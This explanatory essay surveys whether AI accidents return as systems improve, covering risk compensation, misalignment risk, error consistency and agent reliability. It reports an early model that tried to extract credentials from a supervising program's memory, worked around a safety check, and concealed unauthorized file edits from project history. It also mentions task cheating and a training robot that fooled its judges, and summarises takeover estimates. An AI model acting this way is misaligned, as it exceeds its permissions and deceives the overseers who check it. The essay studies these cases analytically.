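Srivastava and Sah leave testing the model to future work. They think a good test would need more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 from systems with low automation, and a count of the deployments those incidents came from. They also leave open whether more automated systems tend to handle higher-stakes decisions, which matters because higher stakes caused most of the damage in the invoice example.

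### Whether accidents have to return

People don't have to delegate more to a system when it becomes more capable. A client can hire an experienced guide for an easy climb and be safer than with a novice. Airlines similarly kept two pilots on board as aircraft became safer. How people respond to a better system depends on them and their circumstances, so greater capability doesn't necessarily bring accidents back.

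Users don't fully control this risk. When a model's methods become harder to follow, someone who checks its work as much as before may catch fewer errors. A more capable model can also do more with the permissions it already has, including more damage. A company that upgrades to a better model without changing its rules may therefore find that a larger share of errors goes uncaught and that those errors are more severe.

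Anthropic's experience suggests that people can quickly start delegating more to AI systems as they become more reliable. Within weeks of getting Mythos Preview, its staff were using the model quite broadly, often with more powerful tools and less frequent human involvement than they had allowed earlier models. Anthropic reported in its risk assessment that people used the model more autonomously than any before it. This evidence comes from one company, whose staff may be unusually keen to find out what their own models can do.

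Whether total harm increased is less clear. Anthropic presents its statement about the greatest risk as a belief, and a few dozen incidents in six weeks could be more or fewer than Opus 4.6 would have caused. To find out, Anthropic would have to compare the two models' incidents over similar periods, including how much harm they did and how much work each model had done.

The end of the Mythos Preview story looks more like the last row of the invoice table than the row above it. Anthropic retrained the model and saw no more incidents of the most severe kind. Its staff presumably kept trusting the model about as much as before, so the further improvement probably brought the harm back down. Two months later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public, and a model with so many more users has to make errors far less often to keep expected harm from rising.

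## The view that people trade added safety for riskier use

Whether accidents return as AI systems improve depends partly on how people use a safer system. Economists have argued about a similar question since the 1970s. They call it risk compensation when people take more risks with something because it has become safer. For example, a driver with better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely. The riskier behaviour can cancel some or all of the added safety, or even leave people less safe than before.

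Risk compensation is a slightly different worry from the one about the mountaineering guide, because people are responding to added safety rather than greater skill. If the effect is strong enough, even work that only makes AI systems less dangerous could leave people no safer.

### Safer cars

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began requiring safety features in cars, including seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. The economist Sam Peltzman wanted to measure the benefit, so he had a research assistant estimate what the death rate would have been without the rules, for comparison with the actual rate. The assistant couldn't find any benefit, as Peltzman recalled in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt* (2016).

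Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that drivers had responded to car safety rules by taking more risks. A seat belt makes a crash less dangerous for the driver, who then has less reason to avoid one. On this account the rules protected people inside cars, but riskier driving cancelled the gain by killing more pedestrians and other people outside cars, whom the rules did not protect.

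Other researchers soon disputed this. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited several studies in which seat belts and safer designs had substantially reduced occupant deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found that drivers took some extra risks, but the engineering improvements seemed to far outweigh this effect. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or no sign of riskier driving.

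Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most tests had found some offsetting behaviour but had used aggregate data, such as national figures. This is a weakness because national figures can show that more pedestrians died in a given year, but not whether the drivers who hit them had the safer cars.

The effect seems to be much stronger in motor racing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* finds that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. Between 1963 and 1973, safety changes left the estimated number of driver casualties unchanged on average. The estimated response was stronger when the analysis covered only changes in the chance that an accident would be fatal.

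In ordinary driving, risk compensation is usually partial and sometimes undetectable, while in racing it can be complete. It is probably never entirely absent. In a well-known thought experiment, carmakers replace the seat belt with a metal spike that points from the steering wheel at the driver's chest, and hardly anyone doubts that people would then drive more carefully.

### A developer choosing how far to go

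Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) presents a simple model that helps explain why the effect is large in some settings and small in others. Its example is an AI developer that risks an existential catastrophe, but the same mathematics applies to anyone who deploys something that may go badly wrong. Trammell takes no position on how large the effect is for AI.

In the model, people outside the developer first do an amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is, how widely it deploys the system, or both. Trammell measures C by how much the developer gains from it. If there is a catastrophe, the developer gets nothing. If there isn't, it gets C + k, where k is how much better the developer considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The chance of no catastrophe is

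P = e^(−C/S)

With C at zero, nothing can go wrong and P is 1. As C increases, P falls, but it falls more slowly when there has been more safety work. The developer chooses C to maximise its expected gain:

(C + k) × e^(−C/S)

A higher C makes success more valuable and less likely. The best choice is where these two effects balance, which is where the derivative with respect to C is zero:

e^(−C/S) × (1 − (C + k)/S) = 0, so C = S − k

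This applies when S is greater than k. With less safety work than that, the developer does best to leave C at zero. Above that point, every extra unit of safety work leads the developer to add a unit of capability. Putting C = S − k back into the formula for P gives

P = e^(k/S − 1)

As S grows, k/S shrinks, so P falls. With k = 1, the chance of no catastrophe is 1 at S = 1, 0.61 at S = 2 and 0.47 at S = 4, so safety work has made a catastrophe more likely. If the developer had not reacted and C had stayed at 1, going from S = 2 to S = 4 would have raised P from 0.61 to 0.78.

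Trammell compares safety work to a price cut, because a developer chooses more capability when it carries less risk. How much more depends on k. A developer with k = 0 has nothing to lose, so it doubles C whenever S doubles, and P stays at 0.37 regardless of safety work. A developer with k = 1 is more cautious at first because it wants to keep what it already has. As the possible gains grow, what it already has matters less by comparison, and it behaves more like the developer with k = 0. Safety work would raise P only if the developer thought life without AI was worse than a catastrophe.

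These results assume that more capability is always worth more to the developer. In practice, beyond some point, extra capability or wider deployment adds nothing or costs more than it brings in. Suppose that point is C = 3. Once S reaches 4, the developer has all the capability it can use, and any further safety work reduces the risk.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C), capped at 3 | Chance of no catastrophe | Same chance if there were no cap |
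|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.38 |

The risk of catastrophe therefore rises from zero to 53% and then falls to 10%. It rises while the developer responds to added safety by adding capability, and falls once there is no more capability to add. The risk returns to its level at S = 2 only when safety work reaches 6, three times as much.

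Trammell uses aircraft as a real-life example. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly in them and there would be fewer crashes than there are. Early safety improvements led people to start flying, so crashes increased. Later improvements made flying much safer, because passengers would gain only a slightly cheaper ticket and a few minutes from reckless flying. In racing, by contrast, going a little faster can win the race, so drivers have a reason to trade any added safety for speed.

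AI agents probably resemble both, depending on the job. Someone who wants pages renumbered gains little from letting an agent take more risks, so a safer agent should lose fewer files. A company that has an agent draft its payments could gain a good deal by letting it send them too, and may do so as soon as that seems safe enough.

The exact numbers depend on the formula for P. Trammell says that the results also hold for P = S/(C + S), but this is not quite right, because once S is greater than k, the developer gains from every increase in C and so has no best choice without a cap. With the cap at 3 and k = 1, risk still rises and then falls, but the rise is a sudden jump. The developer goes from C = 0 straight to C = 3 as soon as S passes 1, and P drops from 1 to 0.25. P then climbs to 0.57 at S = 4 and 0.91 at S = 30.

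The developer isn't making a mistake here. In the version without a cap, its expected gain rises from 1 at S = 1 to 1.21 at S = 2 and 1.89 at S = 4, even though a catastrophe becomes more likely. Other people would have no reason to object if they shared its gains and its view of the danger, but they usually don't share both.

### When other people bear the harm

The "dangerous valley" that Guest and colleagues describe can be wide. In it, a system is safe enough for its developer to deploy but not safe enough for society.

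Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a system earns its developer $10 billion and benefits everyone else by $20 billion. A catastrophe would cost the developer $100 billion, which is all it has, and would cost society as a whole $10 trillion. On average, the developer gains from releasing the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but society gains only if the chance is below 0.3%. If the chance is between 0.3% and 10%, the developer releases a system that society would be better off without.

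If the chance of catastrophe is 12%, the developer keeps the system to itself and nobody is harmed. If safety work lowers the chance to 9%, the developer releases the system, and the expected loss is $900 billion while the benefits are $30 billion. Further safety work that lowers the chance to 5% reduces the expected loss to $500 billion, although society would still prefer no release. In this example, safety work does harm only when it lowers the chance of catastrophe from above 10% to below it.

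Guest and colleagues therefore want to change who can cross that line, and on what terms. Their suggestions include licences for risky systems and tighter security to stop reckless groups from stealing and deploying them. They still strongly support alignment work, and expect institutions can manage the valley well enough to make that work very beneficial overall.

A developer can also enter the valley without realising it. Guest and colleagues warn of a false sense of security, and give the example of a robot in training that learned to fool the people judging it into thinking it was grasping an object by putting its hand between the object and the camera. In Trammell's model, a developer that believes there has been twice as much safety work as the actual amount, S, will choose a capability of C = 2S − k. With S = 2, k = 1 and no cap, it chooses a capability of 3 instead of 1, and the chance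 of no catastrophe falls from 0.61 to 0.22.

Guest and colleagues even suggest that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, without making fuller use of the alignment techniques available at the time. The chatbot's blatant misbehaviour made more people aware of the problem and did little harm. Those techniques might have hidden the problem in Sydney but failed on more capable systems later.

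### Rival states

Competition gives people another reason to trade added safety for riskier use. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to be first with a risky technology, such as an AI weapon. In the model, when the states are holding back from the riskiest versions, risk compensation can weaken or reverse the benefit of making those versions safer.

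Each state's technical knowledge rises by chance through three levels. Each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, at a higher risk of a disaster that hurts its rival as well as itself. A state that reaches the third level can deploy safely, so waiting has some value. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by an amount between 0 and 1, which Stafford and colleagues call enmity.

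In one of their worked examples, enmity is fairly low, at 0.3, and one state is a level ahead. What happens depends on how likely the most powerful version is to cause a disaster each time a state uses it:

- Above about 20%, neither state deploys anything at first. If the one behind catches up, both use only the weaker version.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the state behind still waits, but the leader deploys the weaker version, and both use their most powerful versions if they draw level.
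- Below about 17%, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have.

Research that lowers the risk per use from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race more likely to end in disaster. Below 17%, further improvements help, because both states are already taking as much risk as they can. These thresholds are specific to the example, but Stafford and colleagues prove that the same reversal can occur when the two states are level, and their calculations suggest that it is common when one is ahead. It also occurs when a disaster mainly harms the state that caused it.

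Greater hostility between rivals never makes the race safer in this model, but it does make safety research less likely to backfire, because bitter enemies are already reckless. Less hostile rivals have more restraint to lose, so a small safety improvement can do more damage. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back a safety finding until the work can reduce the risk substantially.

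Their example of such restraint is fully autonomous weapons. Major military powers have refrained from fielding these weapons, partly because they fear horrific mistakes such as killing civilians. Partial progress on safety could persuade governments that the weapons are safe enough even though the weapons still make many errors. Those errors would be accidents in the narrow sense, but the model also covers disasters that are not accidents, such as terrorists obtaining a weapon.

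### Whether anyone is holding back

Risk compensation can occur only if concern for safety is holding someone back. If developers are already doing everything they can profitably do, making their systems safer won't lead them to do more. One reader of Trammell's post raised this objection and said the world showed little such restraint. Trammell largely agreed about 2024, but expected restraint to matter more once AI systems promised enormous benefits and posed large risks.

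This trade has arguably already happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes AI systems more reliable by training them on people's judgements of their answers. Trammell suggests that the added reliability may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argues that solving "legible" safety problems can do harm because it brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve more obscure ones. Legible problems are those that company leaders and policymakers can understand, and these decision-makers are unlikely to allow deployment until someone solves them. They may miss the obscure problems. Dai would rather have researchers make those problems easier to see.

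Several commenters doubted that leaders delay deployment even when problems are obvious. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving the company's chatbot, Grok. Another expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even if someone clearly showed them a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems.

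Developers now show some restraint. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5 to the public only with extra safeguards. This fits the pattern in which added safety leads to wider use, but it doesn't show whether total harm rose or fell.

For everyday accidents, the people holding back are mostly users. Many companies have an agent only draft work that it could carry out by itself, mainly because they don't yet trust it. This restraint is probably common, so risk compensation may well matter more for lost files and mistaken payments than for the catastrophes that Trammell and Dai have in mind.

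### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue that safety work could do harm even if nobody changes their behaviour in response. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. They say it would be wrong to give it to her, because without chalk she will fall soon and break a few bones, whereas with it she will get higher first and the fall may kill her.

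The climber would go as high as she could with or without chalk, which just keeps her on the rock for longer. So the objection that developers are already going as fast as they can is a good reply to Trammell and Dai, but not to this argument.

For AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen. Cappelen and colleagues suggest counting an event that is directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
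2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety work means that AI is likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

In a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, Cappelen and colleagues present a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to the highly implausible conclusion that people should not do safety work of this kind. They ask which premise is wrong. They exempt measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, which don't obviously make the instruments more dangerous over time.

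One problem with this view is its focus on the first failure. Suppose that AI has a 50% chance of failing in any year, and that a failure does 1 unit of harm in the first year, 2 in the second and so on. On average, the first failure comes in year 2 and does 2 units of harm. If safety work cuts the yearly chance to 10%, the first failure comes on average in year 10 and does 10 units of harm, five times as much. But over the first ten years, the expected harm from all failures is 27.5 units without the safety work and 5.5 units with it.

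In reply to a similar objection, Cappelen and colleagues argue that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every climb in a series worse. This reply is more convincing if every fall sends the climber back to the ground. In the example, failures would then do 2 units of harm every two years or 10 units every ten years, so safety work would make no difference on average. If harm grew faster than height, safety work would make things worse. But AI developers don't usually have to start over after an accident. After the incidents with early versions of Mythos Preview, Anthropic retrained the model and went on to release more capable ones. The argument seems to fail for accidents that people can recover from. It is stronger for a disaster too large to recover from.

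The first premise is also doubtful. If the chance of a failure is 1% this year and halves every year after that, the chance that one ever happens is about 2%. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety measures always depend on fallible people, rules and equipment, so their reliability is limited. They add that safety is harder to achieve than destruction because it requires precision. If the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, a failure is certain eventually. But their arguments are reasons to expect some risk to remain, and that risk could still shrink enough to make a failure unlikely for a very long time. Safety work that halves the chance of a failure ever happening is worthwhile unless it at least doubles the harm a failure would do.

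Another reply is to limit the damage when accidents happen. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, unless they encourage faster development of more powerful AI. They also accept that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because a climber can use them to climb and can grab them when she falls. Backups play a similar role for AI agents. Dropbox's copy of William Baude's syllabus would have been just as useful if a much more capable agent had deleted the files. People with backups may be tempted to let agents do more, but most of the extra risk is to files they can restore.

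The third premise covers only safety work that lets AI become more powerful before it fails. On the LessWrong forum, one reader objected that Cappelen and colleagues had overlooked the main measure AI safety advocates want, a pause in AI development. A pause is more like persuading the climber to come down. Cappelen and colleagues themselves say that their argument, if people take it seriously, could lead to bans on certain kinds of AI research or restrictions on hardware.

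## The view that intent, not error, is the main danger in capable systems

People who worry about misalignment can accept that better AI systems make fewer mistakes. They think the larger danger is a system that pursues an aim nobody gave it, because the better a system is at achieving an unwanted aim, the more harm it does. On this view, accidents could become very rare while the total danger kept rising.

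An invented example shows why intent can matter more than the number of errors. Suppose an agent takes a million actions in a year, and ten of them could do severe harm if they went wrong. A careless agent that goes wrong at random in one action in 10,000 makes about 100 errors, but the chance that any of them falls on one of those ten actions is only about 0.1%. A hostile agent can behave perfectly the rest of the time and go wrong on exactly those ten. It makes a tenth as many errors and, on average, does 10,000 times as much severe harm. (Real mistakes are less evenly spread, since dangerous actions are often difficult ones too, so the true gap would probably be smaller.)

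### Why misalignment risk may grow with capability

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons. Redwood is an AI safety organisation that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their developers.

First, more capable systems are more likely to become seriously misaligned without anyone noticing. Redwood expects more of their reasoning to happen in a form that people can't read, and more of their ability to come from training on long tasks, which it thinks makes misalignment more likely. Second, people will give more capable systems more work and wider permissions, with less checking. Third, undermining human control is difficult, so only a very capable system could do it. Such a system might quietly sabotage a company's computer security or safety research, or escape the company's control. Even after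 escaping, it would have to outcompete humans to take power.

Wider permissions and weaker checks also make accidents worse, as Anthropic argued with its analogy of a mountaineering guide. But accidents have no real equivalent of hidden misalignment or skill at seizing power, because a system that makes a mistake isn't trying to make the damage large or hard to detect.

Redwood Research guesses that AI systems able to make AI research three times as fast would pose risks about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. The figure rises to 5% for systems that make research ten times as fast, and to 25% for systems that can just about automate it completely. These guesses, which Redwood calls very uncertain, assume that the AI company makes no special effort against misalignment that isn't obvious.

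The figures cover only misalignment, so they don't show that errors matter less. That conclusion also requires the danger from accidents to shrink, or at least to grow more slowly than the danger from misalignment. This might not happen if the wide permissions that would help a misaligned system also let a well-meaning one do enormous damage by mistake.

### Two ways to be wrong 10% of the time

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure whether AI models fail by getting the same wrong result each time or by being inconsistent. They did the research through a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

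Suppose two models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions many times, and each is wrong 10% of the time. One has a 10% chance of a wrong answer on every question, every time. The other always gets the same ten questions wrong, so only its errors are predictable.

Statisticians call a consistent error bias and an inconsistent one variance. If a wrong answer scores 1 and a right answer scores 0, the average error splits exactly into two parts:

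error = bias² + variance

A perfect model would always score 0, so a model's bias on a question is its average score. Variance is the average squared distance between the model's individual scores and that average. The model that errs at random averages 0.1 on each question, so its bias² is 0.01 and its variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The other model has a bias of 1 on ten questions and 0 on the rest, and its variance is always 0 because its answers never vary.

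| | Wrong at random | Always wrong on the same ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bias² | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Variance | 0.09 | 0 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.9 | 0 |

Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error. It runs from 0, when a model always makes the same errors, to 1, when its errors are entirely inconsistent. They score coding tasks much as in this example, with a 1 or a 0 for each software test. For multiple-choice questions they use a formula based on probabilities, and they got similar results with other formulas.

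A model can make more mistakes than another and still have a lower error-incoherence. A model that was wrong at random half the time would score 0.5, compared with 0.9 for the model that is wrong 10% of the time.

Intent is linked to bias because a model pursuing a wrong goal should keep producing the same unwanted outcome, whereas a "hot mess" model produces a different outcome each time. Hägele and colleagues compare these inconsistent failures to industrial accidents. They imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, so the plant melts down.

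### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a model family whose weights anyone can download. These models date from 2025 and are much weaker than today's. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and safety questions, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training goals. The team usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

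The clearest result was that error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer. In software repair, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions the model took. When asked a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time.

Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To check, the team split the model's answers to each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but the errors after longer reasoning were much less consistent.

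Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although Hägele and colleagues call this last trend noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

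Hägele and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't reliably more consistent in their errors, and that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They make an important exception for goals that developers train for by mistake, because they worry that if a developer rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias will dominate as other errors shrink. This is close to the view that intent matters more in capable systems, although the unwanted aim here comes from the developer's mistake.

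### Whether inconsistent errors rule out a dangerous aim

The LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. By this measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent, while a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is extremely incoherent, even though it is hardly ever wrong and might be very good at pursuing a goal.

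The post also disputes the emphasis on model size, arguing that larger models were as consistent as smaller ones, or more so, in most of the experiments. In Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. According to the post, though, the paper could fairly have reported a result about task length.

A member of the research team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researcher also conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, took responsibility for a hasty blog post about the research and revised it, but defended the paper. Sohl-Dickstein argued that a nearly perfect model whose rare failures were inconsistent would leave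 people in a much better position, because its bad behaviour would be less likely to have a significant cumulative effect.

The two sides also disagreed about deceptive systems. According to the critique, the paper basically rules them out by assumption. Sohl-Dickstein says such a system would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true only if the deception happens during the test. A system that behaved well until it had a real chance to seize power would show neither bias nor variance beforehand.

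Another critic on LessWrong accepted the definition for the sake of argument but questioned the comparison of longer and shorter reasoning on the same question. For many questions, perhaps only one answer has a short plausible argument, while several have long ones. Any model would then give more varied answers when it reasoned for longer, because of the questions themselves. This seems a fair objection to drawing conclusions about how models work. It matters less to someone planning to use an agent for a long task, who can expect less predictable failures whether the cause is the model or the questions.

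A system could also become less coherent and more dangerous at the same time, a possibility Sohl-Dickstein raised in the 2023 blog post that proposed the hot mess theory. For that post, a small group of researchers ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Within each category, the more intelligent ones tended to be ranked as less coherent, though the second group often disagreed about what counted as coherent. Sohl-Dickstein cautioned that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. In an invented example, a system with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% coherently has an effectiveness of 30.

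The study is decent evidence that long tasks produce inconsistent errors, at least in the models it tested, but much weaker evidence about whether future systems will have dangerous aims.

### Why it matters whether errors are random

The difference between random and repeated errors is useful even to someone with no view on AI takeover, because each calls for different precautions.

If a model is wrong at random 10% of the time, a user can ask it the same yes-or-no question three times and take the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two answers are wrong, and the chance of that is

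3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Three runs therefore cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, and five runs cut it to about 0.9%. The model that always gets the same ten questions wrong would still have a 10% error rate after a thousand runs.

Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they combined o4-mini's answers to science questions. Averaging the probabilities from several runs reduced variance in proportion to the number of runs but left bias unchanged.

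A user could consult a different model instead, but that helps only if the two models make different errors. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models grow larger and more capable. If so, a second opinion from another leading model may be less useful than it seems, especially on questions where every model has learned the same falsehood.

Voting is also less useful for actions than for answers. An agent can't delete a folder three times and keep the majority result. It could propose the deletion several times and go ahead only if most of the proposals agreed, which would have a good chance of stopping a random blunder. But in a long task every action changes what comes next, so a user would have to repeat the vote at each step or run the whole task on several copies of the system. Hägele and colleagues consider voting impractical for real-world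 actions because people usually can't reset the world to try again.

Random errors are harder to find in testing, though. If an agent wipes a directory in one run out of 1,000, a developer who tries the task 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. An error that occurs every time shows up on the first try if the developer tests that task. If nobody tests it, the error can affect every user who gives the agent that task, perhaps all on the same day.

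### Mistakes at the limit of ability

*Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, another LessWrong post, argues that mistakes won't disappear once systems are intelligent enough, contrary to what someone who thinks intent is the main danger may expect. The argument is that people and machines learn practical skills by trying things and failing, and that there is always a harder problem to try. A superintelligent system that attempted something radically new would have no earlier experience to draw on, and it might kill everyone by getting some very advanced physics wrong.

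One commenter replied that mistakes would almost disappear above some extreme level of intelligence, because a system that intelligent could build accurate simulations from little data and test its plans in them. Another pointed out that humans make mistakes too, such as the error in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that these mistakes hardly help chimpanzees in a conflict with humans.

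The chimpanzee example is a good reply to anyone who hopes that errors will protect people from a hostile system. The post's author doesn't share that hope, and explained in the comments that fallibility makes superintelligence more dangerous, since it could then kill people by accident as well as on purpose. The argument about simulations is stronger for familiar work than for new work, because simulations depend on existing knowledge, and a system doing something truly new may have no data on the effect that matters.

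Errors could also lead to misalignment. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) describes an argument by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth about "slop", or poor work that people can't properly check. Suppose an early AI system does safety research for its developer and produces a method for controlling stronger systems that looks sound but isn't. The developer believes the problem is solved and builds the stronger system, which could have bad intentions even if the early system had none.

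### When a system breaks a rule to finish the job

The division between error and intent is hardest to apply when a system breaks a rule to do what its user asked. In one session that Anthropic describes, a user asked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it didn't have the credentials to sign the change. When the user replied that it had signed changes before, the model searched for credentials and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it.

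Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during the search, using patterns that researchers have matched to particular concepts. A pattern linked to security risks became active when the model first inspected the running programs and grew stronger as it scanned their memory. Other active patterns related to persisting after failure and finding another method. Anthropic found signs that the model represented its actions as unsafe or as crossing a boundary, but no clear evidence that it represented them as wrong. Anthropic speculated that the model's drive to finish the task had outweighed its assessment of the risk.

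In another session, an automated safety check stopped the model from putting a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model acknowledged that the check was right, then planned to leave the setting out and add a comment telling the user to supply it later. Internal patterns linked to evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active as it wrote the comment. But when a second tool translated the model's internal activity into ordinary language, the resulting text described the workaround as legitimate. The check blocked this attempt too, and the model then wrote a harmless script.

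These signals are easy to over-interpret. When Anthropic artificially strengthened a pattern for "unsafe and risky code" in the session with the credentials, the model often refused to continue, so the pattern seems to act as a warning as well as represent the idea of such code. In a training exercise, a bug left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A pattern linked to guilt over wrongdoing became active, although emptying the files was a valid way to do the task.

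Other experiments make the destructive actions look more like haste than malice. Strengthening patterns for caution or perfectionism made an early version of the model deliberate more and do less damage. Strengthening patterns for feeling peaceful or relaxed had the opposite effect, which Anthropic found somewhat unexpected.

Under Google DeepMind's definition, harm from such acts counts as a mistake only if the system did not know that its actions would cause harm. A system can know that an action breaks a rule without knowing that it will hurt someone. A taxi driver who speeds to get a passenger to the airport knows about the speed limit, but people would still call a crash an accident, although they would blame the driver. The search for credentials seems similar. The model was trying to do what its user wanted, so any harm would still be an accident.

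Concealment is harder to excuse. One early version of Mythos Preview found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, and made sure the changes wouldn't appear in the project's history. It may have made the edits to help the user, but hiding them worked against the people responsible for checking the model. Harm from the concealment is better described as misalignment, even if the model had no larger plan.

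Greater skill may not prevent the other cases, even if they are called accidents, because a model that represents an action as unsafe and takes it anyway already has much of the understanding needed to avoid them. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* makes the related point that some apparent incompetence is a reason to worry more about AI risk. Developers train AI systems by rewarding certain behaviour, so a system may do a job badly because its training rewarded something other than doing it well.

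Anthropic found some support for this when it had Mythos Preview and a version from earlier in training continue the same partly finished sessions. The fully trained model cheated on tasks and acted overeagerly more often, but took destructive actions modestly less often. In some cases Anthropic traced the bad behaviour to training data that had specifically reinforced it. Removing such data, making the model stop to think and blocking forbidden actions seem more promising ways to prevent these accidents than making the model more capable.

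## Whether AI reliability keeps pace with the work AI is given

Accidents become rarer only if errors fall faster than people give AI systems more work, and work where mistakes do more harm. Developers mostly report how often a model succeeds on a test, and those scores have risen quickly. Someone who leaves a system to do a job unsupervised also needs to know whether it will succeed this time, and how much damage it will do if it fails.

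### Accuracy and reliability in the same agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy and reliability separately. The Princeton University team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

The models worked as agents on two sets of tasks. GAIA, a general test, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where an agent can change bookings and issue refunds. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found mistakes in the remaining 24.

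Each agent did every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, injected faults such as timeouts into about a fifth of the tool calls, and changed the format of dates and data fields. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was. From all this they calculated twelve measures under four headings:

- *Consistency* is whether an agent gets the same result each time, by similar steps and at a similar cost.
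- *Robustness* is how much of its accuracy it keeps when the wording, tools or data formats change.
- *Predictability* is how well its stated confidence matches its results.
- *Safety* is how often it breaks a rule, such as refunding the wrong amount, and how serious the violations are.

One of the consistency measures depends only on p, the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

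An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and so does an agent that fails all five times, because both are perfectly consistent. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The team designed the measures this way so that a more accurate agent would not automatically count as more reliable.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists each agent's accuracy and its overall reliability score, which is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the agents, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

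| Agent | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Telling successes from failures | Tasks with a rule violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 33% |
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 1% |
| Most reliable | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 2% |

How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends on how the lag is measured. From the least accurate agent to the most accurate, accuracy rises by 63 percentage points and reliability by only 16. The gap looks smaller when both are measured by their distance from a perfect score. The share of failed tasks falls by a factor of about four, from 83.3% to 20.0%, while the shortfall in reliability roughly halves, from 0.31 to 0.15.

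The newest models in the study were all noticeably more accurate than their predecessors, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable. On τ-bench, reliability improved slightly.

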